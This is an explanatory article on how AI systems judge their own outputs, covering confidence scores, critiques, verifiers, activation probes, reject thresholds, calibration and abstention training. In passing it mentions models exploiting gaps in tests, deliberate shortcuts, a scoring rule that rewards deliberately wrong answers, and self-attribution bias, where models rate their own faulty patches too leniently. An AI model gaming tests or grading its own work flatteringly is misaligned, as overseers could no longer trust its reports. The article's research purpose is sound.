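# Self-Evaluation in AI Systems: How Models Accept or Reject Their Own Outputs

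## What a self-evaluation component is

In self-evaluation, a learned part of an AI system judges the system's own output. This judgment helps determine whether the system releases the output, revises it, withholds it or passes it to a person. The part that produces the answer, plan or action is called the generator, and the part that judges it is called the self-evaluator. Very often a single model does both at different times. Developers build self-evaluators because an output usually has to leave the system before anyone has checked it, and a proper check may be slow, expensive or unavailable.

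A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands on its own. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who wants such an agent to repair a fault in an authentication service. The engineer asks other agents, all built on the same model, how likely the repair is to succeed. The first, asked before any code exists, answers 72%. The second, asked partway through the work, answers 78%. The third reads the finished patch (the proposed set of changes to the code) and answers 92%. The fourth, told to look for bugs in the patch, answers 85%, but the patch fails. If the engineer had told the system to submit any patch rated above 80% and otherwise try again, it would have submitted the faulty patch. Accepting a bad output in this way is called a false acceptance. Over 100 repair tasks, reviewers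 built on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, gave the patches an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of them worked.

Such a system has four parts. The generator wrote the patch. The signal is the number, 92%. The rule is the 80% cut-off, which the engineer chose and could change without altering the model. The action is what happens after the verdict, such as submitting the patch, trying again, withholding it or asking a person. These parts can fail separately. The ratings in this study were far too high, but Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple rescaling brought the GPT ratings almost exactly into line with the true success rate. Rescaling could not make the ratings better at ranking working patches above failing ones. A working patch outscored a failing one only 58% of the time (an AUROC of 0.58), compared with 50% for guessing, so no cut-off could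 reliably separate the two.

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built all four parts around one unchanged model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model first rates whether it can solve a problem, without working anything out, then solves it and rates the answer. A small classifier, fitted beforehand on 100 other problems, uses the two ratings to decide whether to stop or try again. If there are several attempts, a separate selection step picks one. Accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making four attempts at every question and then aggregating them reached 53.7% and cost nearly twice as much. The selection step doesn't receive the ratings. They helped decide when to retry but were little help in choosing between attempts, because they differed usefully from problem to problem but hardly at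 all between attempts at the same problem.

### Monitoring and control

The two ratings come from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognition into an object-level, which learns and remembers, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of what the object-level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops something at the object-level. Control yields no information about the object-level, so a system that steers itself also needs monitoring. Nelson and Narens also described a "spylike" mechanism that has information but no control.

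One of their findings shows how the two interact. Students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they later recalled only 49% of the items. On the simplest reading, the control worked, since the students stopped when they judged that they were ready, but that judgement was wrong.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses the same distinction and adds the case of control without monitoring, a blanket policy that treats right and wrong outputs alike. For example, a system might send every tenth patch to a human reviewer. Cao and colleagues found something closer to monitoring without control in nine language models. The models' self-ratings tracked correctness, but the models did not consistently spend more or less reasoning on the questions they rated low. For this reason, their system keeps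 the rule outside the model.

Whether an unused rating counts as monitoring is partly a matter of definition. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) counts monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available to later evaluation or control. This would exclude a confidence score that the system logs but nothing reads, which Nelson and Narens's scheme would include. Ji and colleagues also stress that "metacognition" refers to a function and does not imply conscious introspection. This caution is useful because the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition and many papers that call any round of reflection and revision "metacognition".

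Self-evaluation components are older than language models. In work from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow showed that a character-reading machine should refuse to classify when the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful an error is compared with a refusal. Pattern recognition researchers call this the reject option. In the early 1980s, actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning trained two parts together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, had a language model criticise and revise its answers using a written list of principles. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces a line from there to Self-Refine (2023), which made critique and revision a general method. The basis for evaluation changed across these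 systems. Chow's machine learned from labelled characters, and the critic learned from rewards from the environment. The model in Constitutional AI relies on its own reading of a text, which raises the question of what checks that reading.

### The language model underneath

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. In a textbook example from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the name "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the upright bar read as "given":

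$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\times P(b\mid a)\times P(c\mid a,b)$$

The system writes text by picking a token, appending it to the context and running the model again. The model's only input in each run is this context, a single sequence containing the instructions, the conversation, any files an agent has opened, and the text the model has already written. Markers in the sequence separate the user's turns from the model's.

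Training sets a model's weights in stages, and they then stay the same from one question to the next. The model uses the weights to compute activations, which are the intermediate values at each layer for each token of a particular context. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller and more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict what people prefer, or, where a test or known solution exists, from a program. The harness is ordinary code around the finished model that assembles the context, runs the tools and carries out rules like the engineer's cut-off.

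One set of weights can both generate and verify solutions because changing the context changes the task. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) is a simple example. When generating, the model receives a problem and earns a reward if its answer matches the reference solution. When verifying, it receives the problem and one of its own candidate solutions, and earns a reward if its judgement of "correct" or "incorrect" matches the label. *V1* (2026) trains both roles on the same batch of fresh solutions, so that verification is always trained on the current model's outputs.

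A model can find fault with an answer it has just preferred to the alternatives because judging an answer is a different computation from generating it. As *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out, if the system always takes the most probable token, its answer is the one the generating process favoured, so that process gives no grounds for calling the answer wrong. Judging starts from the finished answer and can draw on the question and answer together, much as a person who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

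They tested the idea on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered each question, stated its confidence and later gave a yes-or-no verdict on its own answer. Among the wrong answers, the stated confidence helped predict which ones the model would go on to flag (AUROC 0.74), while the token probabilities did no better than chance (0.48). This is decent evidence that the judgement does more than replay the generation. It doesn't show that the judgement is better, because across all the questions the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about as well (0.76) as the stated confidence did (0.74).

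### Forms of self-evaluator

The self-evaluator that needs the least compute is a confidence readout, either the probabilities the generator assigned to its own tokens or a number it gives when asked. A readout gives a degree of confidence without a reason. It is mostly a guide to correctness, though a prompt can ask for a rating of something else.

A written critique gives the reason for a judgment. In another of Kaddour and colleagues' repairs, an ordinary reviewer rated a one-line change that added a field to a list at 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, found that a later function would leave the field out again, and rated the change at 25%. The patch failed. The generator can use a critique like this in its next attempt. A critique can also apply any standard that someone has put into words, so it can address whether an answer follows a policy as well as whether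 it is correct. However, a fluent critique may describe a problem that doesn't exist.

Another kind of self-evaluation component is the trained verifier, a model or an added part of a model that has learned from outputs with known verdicts. According to *Dockerless* (2026), most verifiers for code score a patch from a fixed prompt, but the *Dockerless* verifier first explores the repository with tools. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026), the generator produces text in blocks, and a verifier scores the draft after each one. A low score triggers four alternative versions, the best of which replaces the original. What a verifier can judge depends on its labels. One trained on test results learns to predict whether a patch will pass tests, but a patch can pass every test and still build a database query from unchecked user input. Safety therefore needs a separate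 question, as in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), where models rate the risk of a proposed action from 0 to 10.

A probe is a classifier that uses the generator's internal activations and doesn't need its text. *LatentSift* (2026) scores a coding agent's attempts by comparing activations stored while the agent worked with banks of past successes and failures, so another model doesn't have to reread a long record. How much a probe adds is less certain. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning added little to a prediction of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, although they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. With enough labelled cases, a probe could in principle also look for rule-breaking or deception.

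Self-reports, by contrast, concern the model's own conduct or state, such as whether it guessed, skipped a step or exploited a gap in the tests. A confession, for instance, is a second output, rewarded only for honesty, in which a model reports where its answer fell short. A self-report is the natural way to ask whether the model intended the result, since a broken patch can look the same whether it came from a mistake or a deliberate shortcut, but the report may be false. Nelson and Narens compared human introspection to a telescope, which an astronomer may trust for the view and a student of optics may examine for its distortions. They took the second approach and treated reports as data to be explained.

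### What makes an evaluation "self"

In the authentication example, the reviewing agents had their own prompts and contexts, but Kaddour and colleagues group them with the patch's author because they share the same underlying model. Shared weights are probably the most common meaning of "self", though an evaluator may share only some of its weights with the generator. The verifier in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* uses the generator's frozen weights and adds about 1% more. If the shared weights are still being trained, every update to the generator also changes the evaluator. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) identifies this as one way the scores a system gives itself can rise while its independently measured quality falls.

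A model can evaluate its own output in the context that produced it or in a fresh one, and the choice affects its ratings. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches and rate them, varying only where the patch appeared. When the patch was presented in a fresh conversation, as if from a user, the ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. Simply telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues call the added leniency self-attribution bias. It is strongest in on-policy evaluation, where the model judges what it has just produced, and weak or absent in off-policy evaluation, where it judges fixed outputs from another source.

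In the loosest sense, an evaluation is "self" if the evaluator belongs to the same system as the model that produced the output. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) start from one Qwen model and separately train two agents, one to write a test from a bug description and one to repair the code. The test writer never sees the patch, and the repairer cannot change the test. For one bug in the web framework Django, the first patch checked an argument only if it was non-empty, so it failed to check an empty list. The test exposed the error, and the second patch passed. A single agent that overlooked the empty list could have made the same mistake in both the patch and the test, in which case the faulty patch would have passed.

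Tao and colleagues concede that separate contexts do not make errors independent, because both agents can misread the description in the same way. Separate contexts also do not ensure good tests. Before the special training, Qwen's tests lowered the share of bugs resolved from 61.2% to 57.3%, while tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, raised it to 65.3%. Shared errors do not explain the drop well, because a test that misses the same problem as the patch would leave the patch unchanged. More likely, bad tests led the repairer to change some patches that were already correct.

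### Two senses of "endorse"

Kumaran and colleagues report that Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers and endorsed 68% of its incorrect ones. Here, endorsing an output means giving the verdict that would lead a system to release it. In ordinary speech, the word often also implies that a person accepts a statement as their own, will defend it and answer for it, and will take it back if it turns out to be false.

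Either kind of endorsement can occur without the other. An assistant asked for the best case for an unpopular view should accept a good speech, even if the speech doesn't express the assistant's opinion. It might also withhold a chemical recipe as too dangerous while agreeing with every line. The first kind of endorsement requires only a score and a cut-off. The second would require something in the system that the output expresses and that stays steady across contexts, and an accepting verdict is no evidence of that. Self-attribution bias isn't good evidence of it either, though it may resemble loyalty to one's own work. Standing behind work includes withdrawing it when it proves faulty, and in Khullar and colleagues' code experiments, ratings rose most for the faulty patches.

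## Turning a confidence score into a decision

Whether a system should release a patch with a confidence score of 92% also depends on how much harm would come from releasing a faulty patch and how much from holding back a good one. Chow's rule, devised for character-reading machines, combines the score with these two harms. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) presents it as optimal, meaning that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

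### Chow's rule

Suppose that a released error costs $C$, a rejection costs $r$, and releasing a correct output costs nothing. If an output is right with probability $p$, releasing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Rejecting it costs $r$ whether it was right or wrong. Releasing is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C<r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>1-\frac{r}{C}.$$

If a faulty patch causes ten hours of work and a review takes an engineer one hour, the threshold for accepting a patch is 0.9. The system releases a patch with a 92% chance of working and sends one with an 85% chance to the engineer. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two times. If a review also took ten hours, the threshold would be zero and there would be no reason to reject any patch.

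The costs can differ from one output to the next. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to release an output when its expected loss is below the cost of rejecting it. If rejection costs one hour, a wrong change to a help page might lose two hours, which puts the confidence threshold at 0.5, while a wrong change to payment code might lose a hundred, which puts it at 0.99. A single threshold for both would either reject too many help page changes or release too many payment faults.

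Often nobody can put a number on the costs. A team might instead set the highest error rate it will tolerate among released outputs and release as many as it can, or set the share it must release and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy has the same form in both cases as when the costs are known. It ranks the outputs by expected loss and releases those below a cut-off, with a weighted coin toss for ties at the cut-off if necessary. If reviewers can read 200 patches in every 1,000, the system can send them the 200 riskiest, which requires only a good ranking.

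The version with explicit costs needs a probability, but it doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors matter when they move the estimate across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. For a language model, $p$ is always an estimate and is often inaccurate.

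### Coverage and risk

If a system produces 1,000 outputs, 800 of them right, and its self-evaluator accepts 95% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones, the system releases 760 right outputs and 60 wrong ones. Its coverage (the share of outputs it releases) is 82%. Its selective risk (the share of released outputs that are wrong) is 60 out of 820, or 7.3%, compared with 20% without an evaluator. The system also withholds 180 outputs, 40 of which were right.

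If each released error carries a penalty of 10 and each rejection a penalty of 1, releasing everything would give a total penalty of 2,000 and rejecting everything would give 1,000. Using the evaluator reduces the total to 780. In a harder batch, where only 400 of the 1,000 outputs are right, it accepts 380 right outputs and 180 wrong ones, so 32% of what the system releases is wrong. The total penalty rises to 2,240, compared with 1,000 for rejecting everything. The evaluator accepts the same proportions of right and wrong outputs as before, but the generator produces more wrong ones, so more get through.

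A low average risk can also hide outputs that should have been withheld. Suppose that 100 of the 820 outputs released from the first batch had only a 70% chance of being right. Releasing them has an expected cost of 300, while withholding them would have cost 100. Chow's rule would withhold these 100 because it applies to each output separately, even though more than 90% of the 820 are right.

If the evaluator returns a score, each cut-off gives a coverage and a risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the risk-coverage curve, which plots one against the other, as the full performance profile of such a system. At full coverage, the risk is the generator's own error rate. With a useful score, the risk falls as the system releases fewer outputs, while a worthless score leaves it flat because withholding outputs at random doesn't change the proportion of errors among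 those released. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better.

Comparing two systems at different coverages can be misleading. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first answers about 5% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to answer, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it kept only its most confident 5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore compare error rates at the same coverage.

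### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if outputs scored at 80% are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups outputs by score, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of correct outputs, and averages the gaps. Discrimination is the ability to score correct outputs above wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct output outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The yes-or-no evaluator in the example has an AUROC of 0.825, which stays the same in the harder batch even though the selective risk there is more than four times as high.

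An evaluator that gave each of the first 1,000 outputs a score of 80% would be perfectly calibrated, since 80% of them are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A threshold of 90% would reject every output, and a threshold of 70% would release them all. An evaluator that gave every right output 51% and every wrong one 50% would be terribly calibrated, yet a threshold between those scores would perfectly separate the right outputs from the wrong ones.

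Milder versions of both occur in practice. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested small open models on multiple-choice questions. One likelihood score for TinyLlama had a calibration error of only 0.04 on questions about common misconceptions, but its AUROC was 0.56. The model was right about a quarter of the time and the scores were suitably low, but they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When Qwen-7B judged its own answers to science questions, the AUROC was 0.89 and the calibration error was 0.24.

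Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and then judge each answer true or false. They used 500 labelled answers to fit a curve that converts the raw score into a probability. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), improved from 0.314 to 0.189. As with the patch ratings, rescaling did not change the ranking, so the AUROC stayed at 0.779. At a threshold of 0.85, the calibrated filter released two of 2,000 answers. That was probably appropriate, because the score almost never justified 85% confidence.

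To release more answers, the system needed a score that better separated correct answers from wrong ones. Terven and colleagues fine-tuned a separate scorer on 8,000 labelled answers, which raised the AUROC to 0.852. At the same threshold, the system then released 21% of the answers, and 11% of those were wrong.

The improvement only partly carried over to another set of questions, NQ-Open. The new scorer still ranked answers better than the old one (0.787 against 0.648), but its probabilities came from a curve fitted on the trivia questions. At a threshold of 0.65, 46% of released answers were wrong, and any error rate above 35% is worse than not answering at all. Part of the shortfall came from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. A partial human review found that some answers marked wrong were valid. After those corrections, the result was too close to zero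 to show that the system would have done better than answering no questions.

### Likelihood and the probability of "true"

The cheapest signal is the likelihood of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities, which needs no extra run of the model. Programs usually add logarithms instead, and may divide by the number of tokens $L$:

$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(t_j\mid q,t_{<j}),\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}$$

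Here $q$ is the question and $t_{<j}$ are the tokens before the $j$th. Answers can rank differently by the sum than by the average. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.8 at each step has a likelihood of 0.64, while a ten-token answer with 0.9 at each step has 0.35. The shorter answer ranks higher by the sum but lower by the average.

When likelihood fails as a confidence score, it is typically because it measures how probable the wording is rather than whether the answer is true. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct, but they split probability between them. A falsehood that people often repeat may also have a high likelihood.

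Asking the model directly avoids the first of these problems. In a method from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The program doesn't wait for a written reply. It looks at the scores (logits) that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next token, and converts the difference into a probability:

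$$P(\text{True})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}}-\ell_{\text{False}})}}$$

Computing P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, takes one more pass over the question and answer. In early tests on models of up to 52 billion parameters, Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. With no worked examples in the prompt, calibration was poor and scores clustered near 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration and, to a lesser extent, AUROC. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped with short answers, but less with code and mathematics. Smaller models' answers were easier to judge for models of every size.

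Kadavath and colleagues also trained an added output to predict, before the model answers a question, whether the answer will be correct. Trained on trivia alone, this output had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a story-completion task. Its AUROC on that task rose to 0.85 once the training included similar examples. The prediction also changed with the context. Adding the relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt raised it from 18% to 78% for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame.

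Phalod asked whether the second pass is worth its cost when likelihood is free. The study covers five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. It uses ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. These AUROC values come from the standard prompt:

| Model and questions | Average likelihood | P(True) | Summed likelihood |
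|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

On the science questions, the second pass was a large improvement for Qwen-7B. With a 10% error rate allowed, the system could release 46% of answers using P(True), 33% using summed likelihood and under 1% using average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the signal that needed no second pass did better, and TinyLlama's P(True) tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Changing the opening sentence of the prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's TruthfulQA result from 0.548 to 0.620.

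P(True) judged the answers that average likelihood had picked, whereas summed likelihood picked its own answers and then scored them, so the comparison between the two is imperfect. For Phi-2 on the science questions, P(True) had the better AUROC, but its error rate at 80% coverage was 39%, against 33% for summed likelihood. Summed likelihood's lower error rate may come partly from picking better answers rather than from judging them better.

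P(True) may fail where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the same gap affects both the answer and the check. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, using a related check in which the model judges whether its own answer is correct. The 32-billion-parameter version's judgements were right about 80 to 84% of the time on facts from the training data and about 54% of the time on later events. However, the model answered 80 to 83% of the familiar questions correctly, so calling every answer correct would have scored nearly as well. The 7-billion-parameter version showed the reverse pattern, at 28 to 34% on familiar facts and 61 to 66% on new ones, which is roughly what a model would score if it called nearly every answer wrong. The judgements may therefore reflect a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" more than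 knowledge of particular answers. The comparison is also limited because Ye and colleagues had removed any later questions that a model could answer in open-ended form.

### Stated confidence and agreement among samples

Asking the model for a confidence score takes a few tokens and works with any commercial model, even if the provider hides the token probabilities. The usual failure is overconfidence, as with the patch ratings in the repair tasks. Terven and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that found the same tendency and found that different ways of asking helped unevenly. The score is also generated text, so it can change when the model answers again. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) gives this instability as a reason to estimate confidence in other ways.

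Agreement among samples needs no statement of confidence at all. The system asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and checks how concentrated they are. Semantic entropy is a common measure. If $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

If eight samples out of ten say Paris and the other two name different cities, the entropy is 0.64. If the ten samples split evenly among five cities, it is 1.61. Grouping by meaning deals with the problem of the two Washingtons, but it requires several full generations and a step to compare them. For a coding agent that works for an hour on each patch, ten attempts would take ten hours of agent time, and it is hard to decide whether two patches do the same thing.

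Agreement between samples works best as a confidence signal when a model's errors vary from sample to sample. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, it will repeat it in every sample, and the semantic entropy will be close to zero. Terven and colleagues note that any method of this kind can miss consistent, systematic errors. When errors do vary, agreement can be much better than likelihood at identifying them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used each signal, token probability and semantic entropy, to withhold the same number of the answers that three models gave to three sets of factual questions. On average, 59% of the answers withheld for low token probability were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld for high semantic entropy.

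### Probes on activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on long chains of reasoning in which a model reaches an answer, doubts it and tries again. They split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each piece and compare it with the correct one. Each probe uses the activations at the last token of a piece to estimate the probability that the answer there is correct. In many cases the best probe was linear, a weighted sum of the activations passed through the same curve as P(True).

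On problems like those in training, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for one model on logic puzzles to above 0.9 for another on competition mathematics, though the top result rests on only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems. Calibration error was mostly below 0.1 and at most 0.14. Probes transferred unevenly to other problem sets. One trained on school mathematics worked nearly as well on a broader set of mathematics problems (0.80, against 0.84 for a probe trained on that set) but scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles. Another, trained on logic puzzles, ranked competition answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration error was 0.31, so any cut-off chosen on the puzzles would have been wrong for the competition problems.

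Zhang, Chen and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to stop reasoning. With a cut-off of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a cut-off of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token count. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use that information. The savings are good evidence that many of the later steps were unnecessary, but weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a probe that only recognised easy questions would also stop early on those and beat a fixed limit.

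A trained probe adds almost no computation at run time, but it requires access to the model's activations and labelled answers from that same model. In the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, P(True), semantic entropy and probes all had higher AUROC than average token probability after the models had been trained for accuracy. The probe was the most consistent of the four methods, though semantic entropy was better for one model on two of the three question sets. The lower AUROC of average token probability seems at odds with Phalod's strong results for summed likelihood, but the tasks differ. Phalod's models compared a few fixed options, while the models in this comparison wrote out their reasoning and answered freely, which leaves more room for the wording to affect the likelihood.

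### Training for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated confidence has no effect on that reward, so training has no reason to make it accurate. RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues at MIT, adds a penalty. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward is

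$$R=a-(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right],$$

which is highest when $q=p$. At that point it equals $p^2$, so the model does best by reporting the true probability and still gains by making its answers more accurate.

The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer, and on average it falls with better discrimination as well as better calibration. Suppose that half of the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and the other half 50%. Reporting 70% for all of them is calibrated overall and gives an average penalty of 0.21. Reporting 90% for the first half and 50% for the second lowers the average to 0.17.

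A logarithmic penalty can reward deliberately wrong answers. It is the negative natural log of the probability given to the actual outcome, and it also encourages honest reports, but it has no upper limit. With a 50% chance of being right, an honest attempt would average 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero, which is higher. Under the Brier penalty, the honest attempt averages 0.25 and the deliberately wrong answer still scores zero.

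Two methods from 2026 change what the confidence refers to. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a Brier penalty but has the model express confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* drops the stated number and trains the agreement signal instead, giving extra reward when right answers in a group of samples agree with one another and when wrong ones disagree. Rewarding disagreement among wrong answers addresses the main weakness of agreement, since a misconception that came out differently each time would be easier to catch. Reinforcement learning of this kind already draws a group of samples for every question, so the method needs no extra sampling.

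### Training a model to abstain

A model can instead learn to say "I don't know", so that one set of weights both generates answers and decides when to abstain. TruthRL, a 2025 method by Wei and colleagues, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering has an expected reward of $2p-1$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 0.5 regardless of the questions, and proposes a reward for abstention that adjusts during training. In Chow's terms, TruthRL's reward treats an error as only twice as bad as a rejection. For the engineer whose errors are ten times as bad as rejections, a wrong answer would have to score −9.

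In practice, changing the reward may barely change how often the model answers, even though in theory it should. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, coverage differed by less than five percentage points across the three versions. Terven and colleagues trained models with the intended threshold written in the prompt. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about two points.

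Terven and colleagues suggest part of the explanation. The training compares several sampled responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others. If every sample attempts an answer, a harsher penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. The penalty matters only when some samples answer and others abstain. They do not show that this caused their own results, which were inconclusive across four versions of the training. On the trivia questions, the best of these versions earned a lower average score than the untrained model with a calibrated filter, and the separately trained scorer earned the highest. The scorer had some advantage because it trained on about four times as many questions, though it needed far less computing time.

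When abstention training does work, it isn't obvious what the model has learned. It might withhold the right answers more often, or it might just answer better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. Let $e$ be the error rate before any abstention, $k$ the coverage, $A$ the net number of answers that training corrected divided by the number released, and $D$ the share of withheld answers that would originally have been wrong. Then

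$$\text{risk}=\frac{e}{k}-A-\frac{1-k}{k}\,D.$$

For the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example, $e$ is 0.2, $k$ is 0.82, $A$ is 0 because the evaluator changes no answers, and $D$ is 140 out of 180. The formula gives the same 7.3%.

Average $D$ was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy applied to the original model. The trained model's lower risk came from its better answers, $A$. This suggests training the model only for accuracy and leaving the decision to an outside score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this combination with a probe as the score. Its average risk was 1.5 points below TruthRL's at the same coverage, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of the advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and the combination was slightly behind on the other two models. It was ahead of two other abstention methods, R-Tuning and UCPO, by 8 and 9 points. The tests used models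 of 7 to 8 billion parameters answering factual questions, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to large agents. An outside score would still let the operator move the cut-off.

Training Llama-3.1-8B for accuracy improved its answers but often reduced the AUROC of token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy. A probe refitted to the new model's activations held up much better. A developer who updates the generator should therefore refit the score and choose the cut-off again on fresh labelled outputs, even if the evaluator's prompt and code have not changed.

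## Asking a model to criticise and correct its own answer

A low confidence score gives a system a reason to withhold an answer but doesn't show how to fix it. A written critique can. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model that wrote the answer, which requires no extra training. The model then uses the critique to revise its answer. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether this improves answers, and results from 2026 still conflict.

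### The loop

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) gives the loop as an algorithm for planning problems. The model receives a problem and writes a plan. The same model then receives the problem and the plan in a second prompt, and writes a critique that ends in a verdict. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops and returns the plan. If it is "wrong", the program adds the plan and the critique to the first prompt, and the model plans again. After a fixed number of rounds, the loop returns the latest plan even if the model never judged one correct, so it has no reject option in Chow's sense.

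The critic can go wrong in two ways. It may accept a faulty answer, which ends the loop too early, or it may object to a good answer, which the model may then spoil. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the loop corrects, and $d$ the share of right answers that it damages. The final accuracy is

$$a+(1-a)\,c-a\,d,\qquad\text{which exceeds } a \text{ only if}\qquad \frac{c}{d}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

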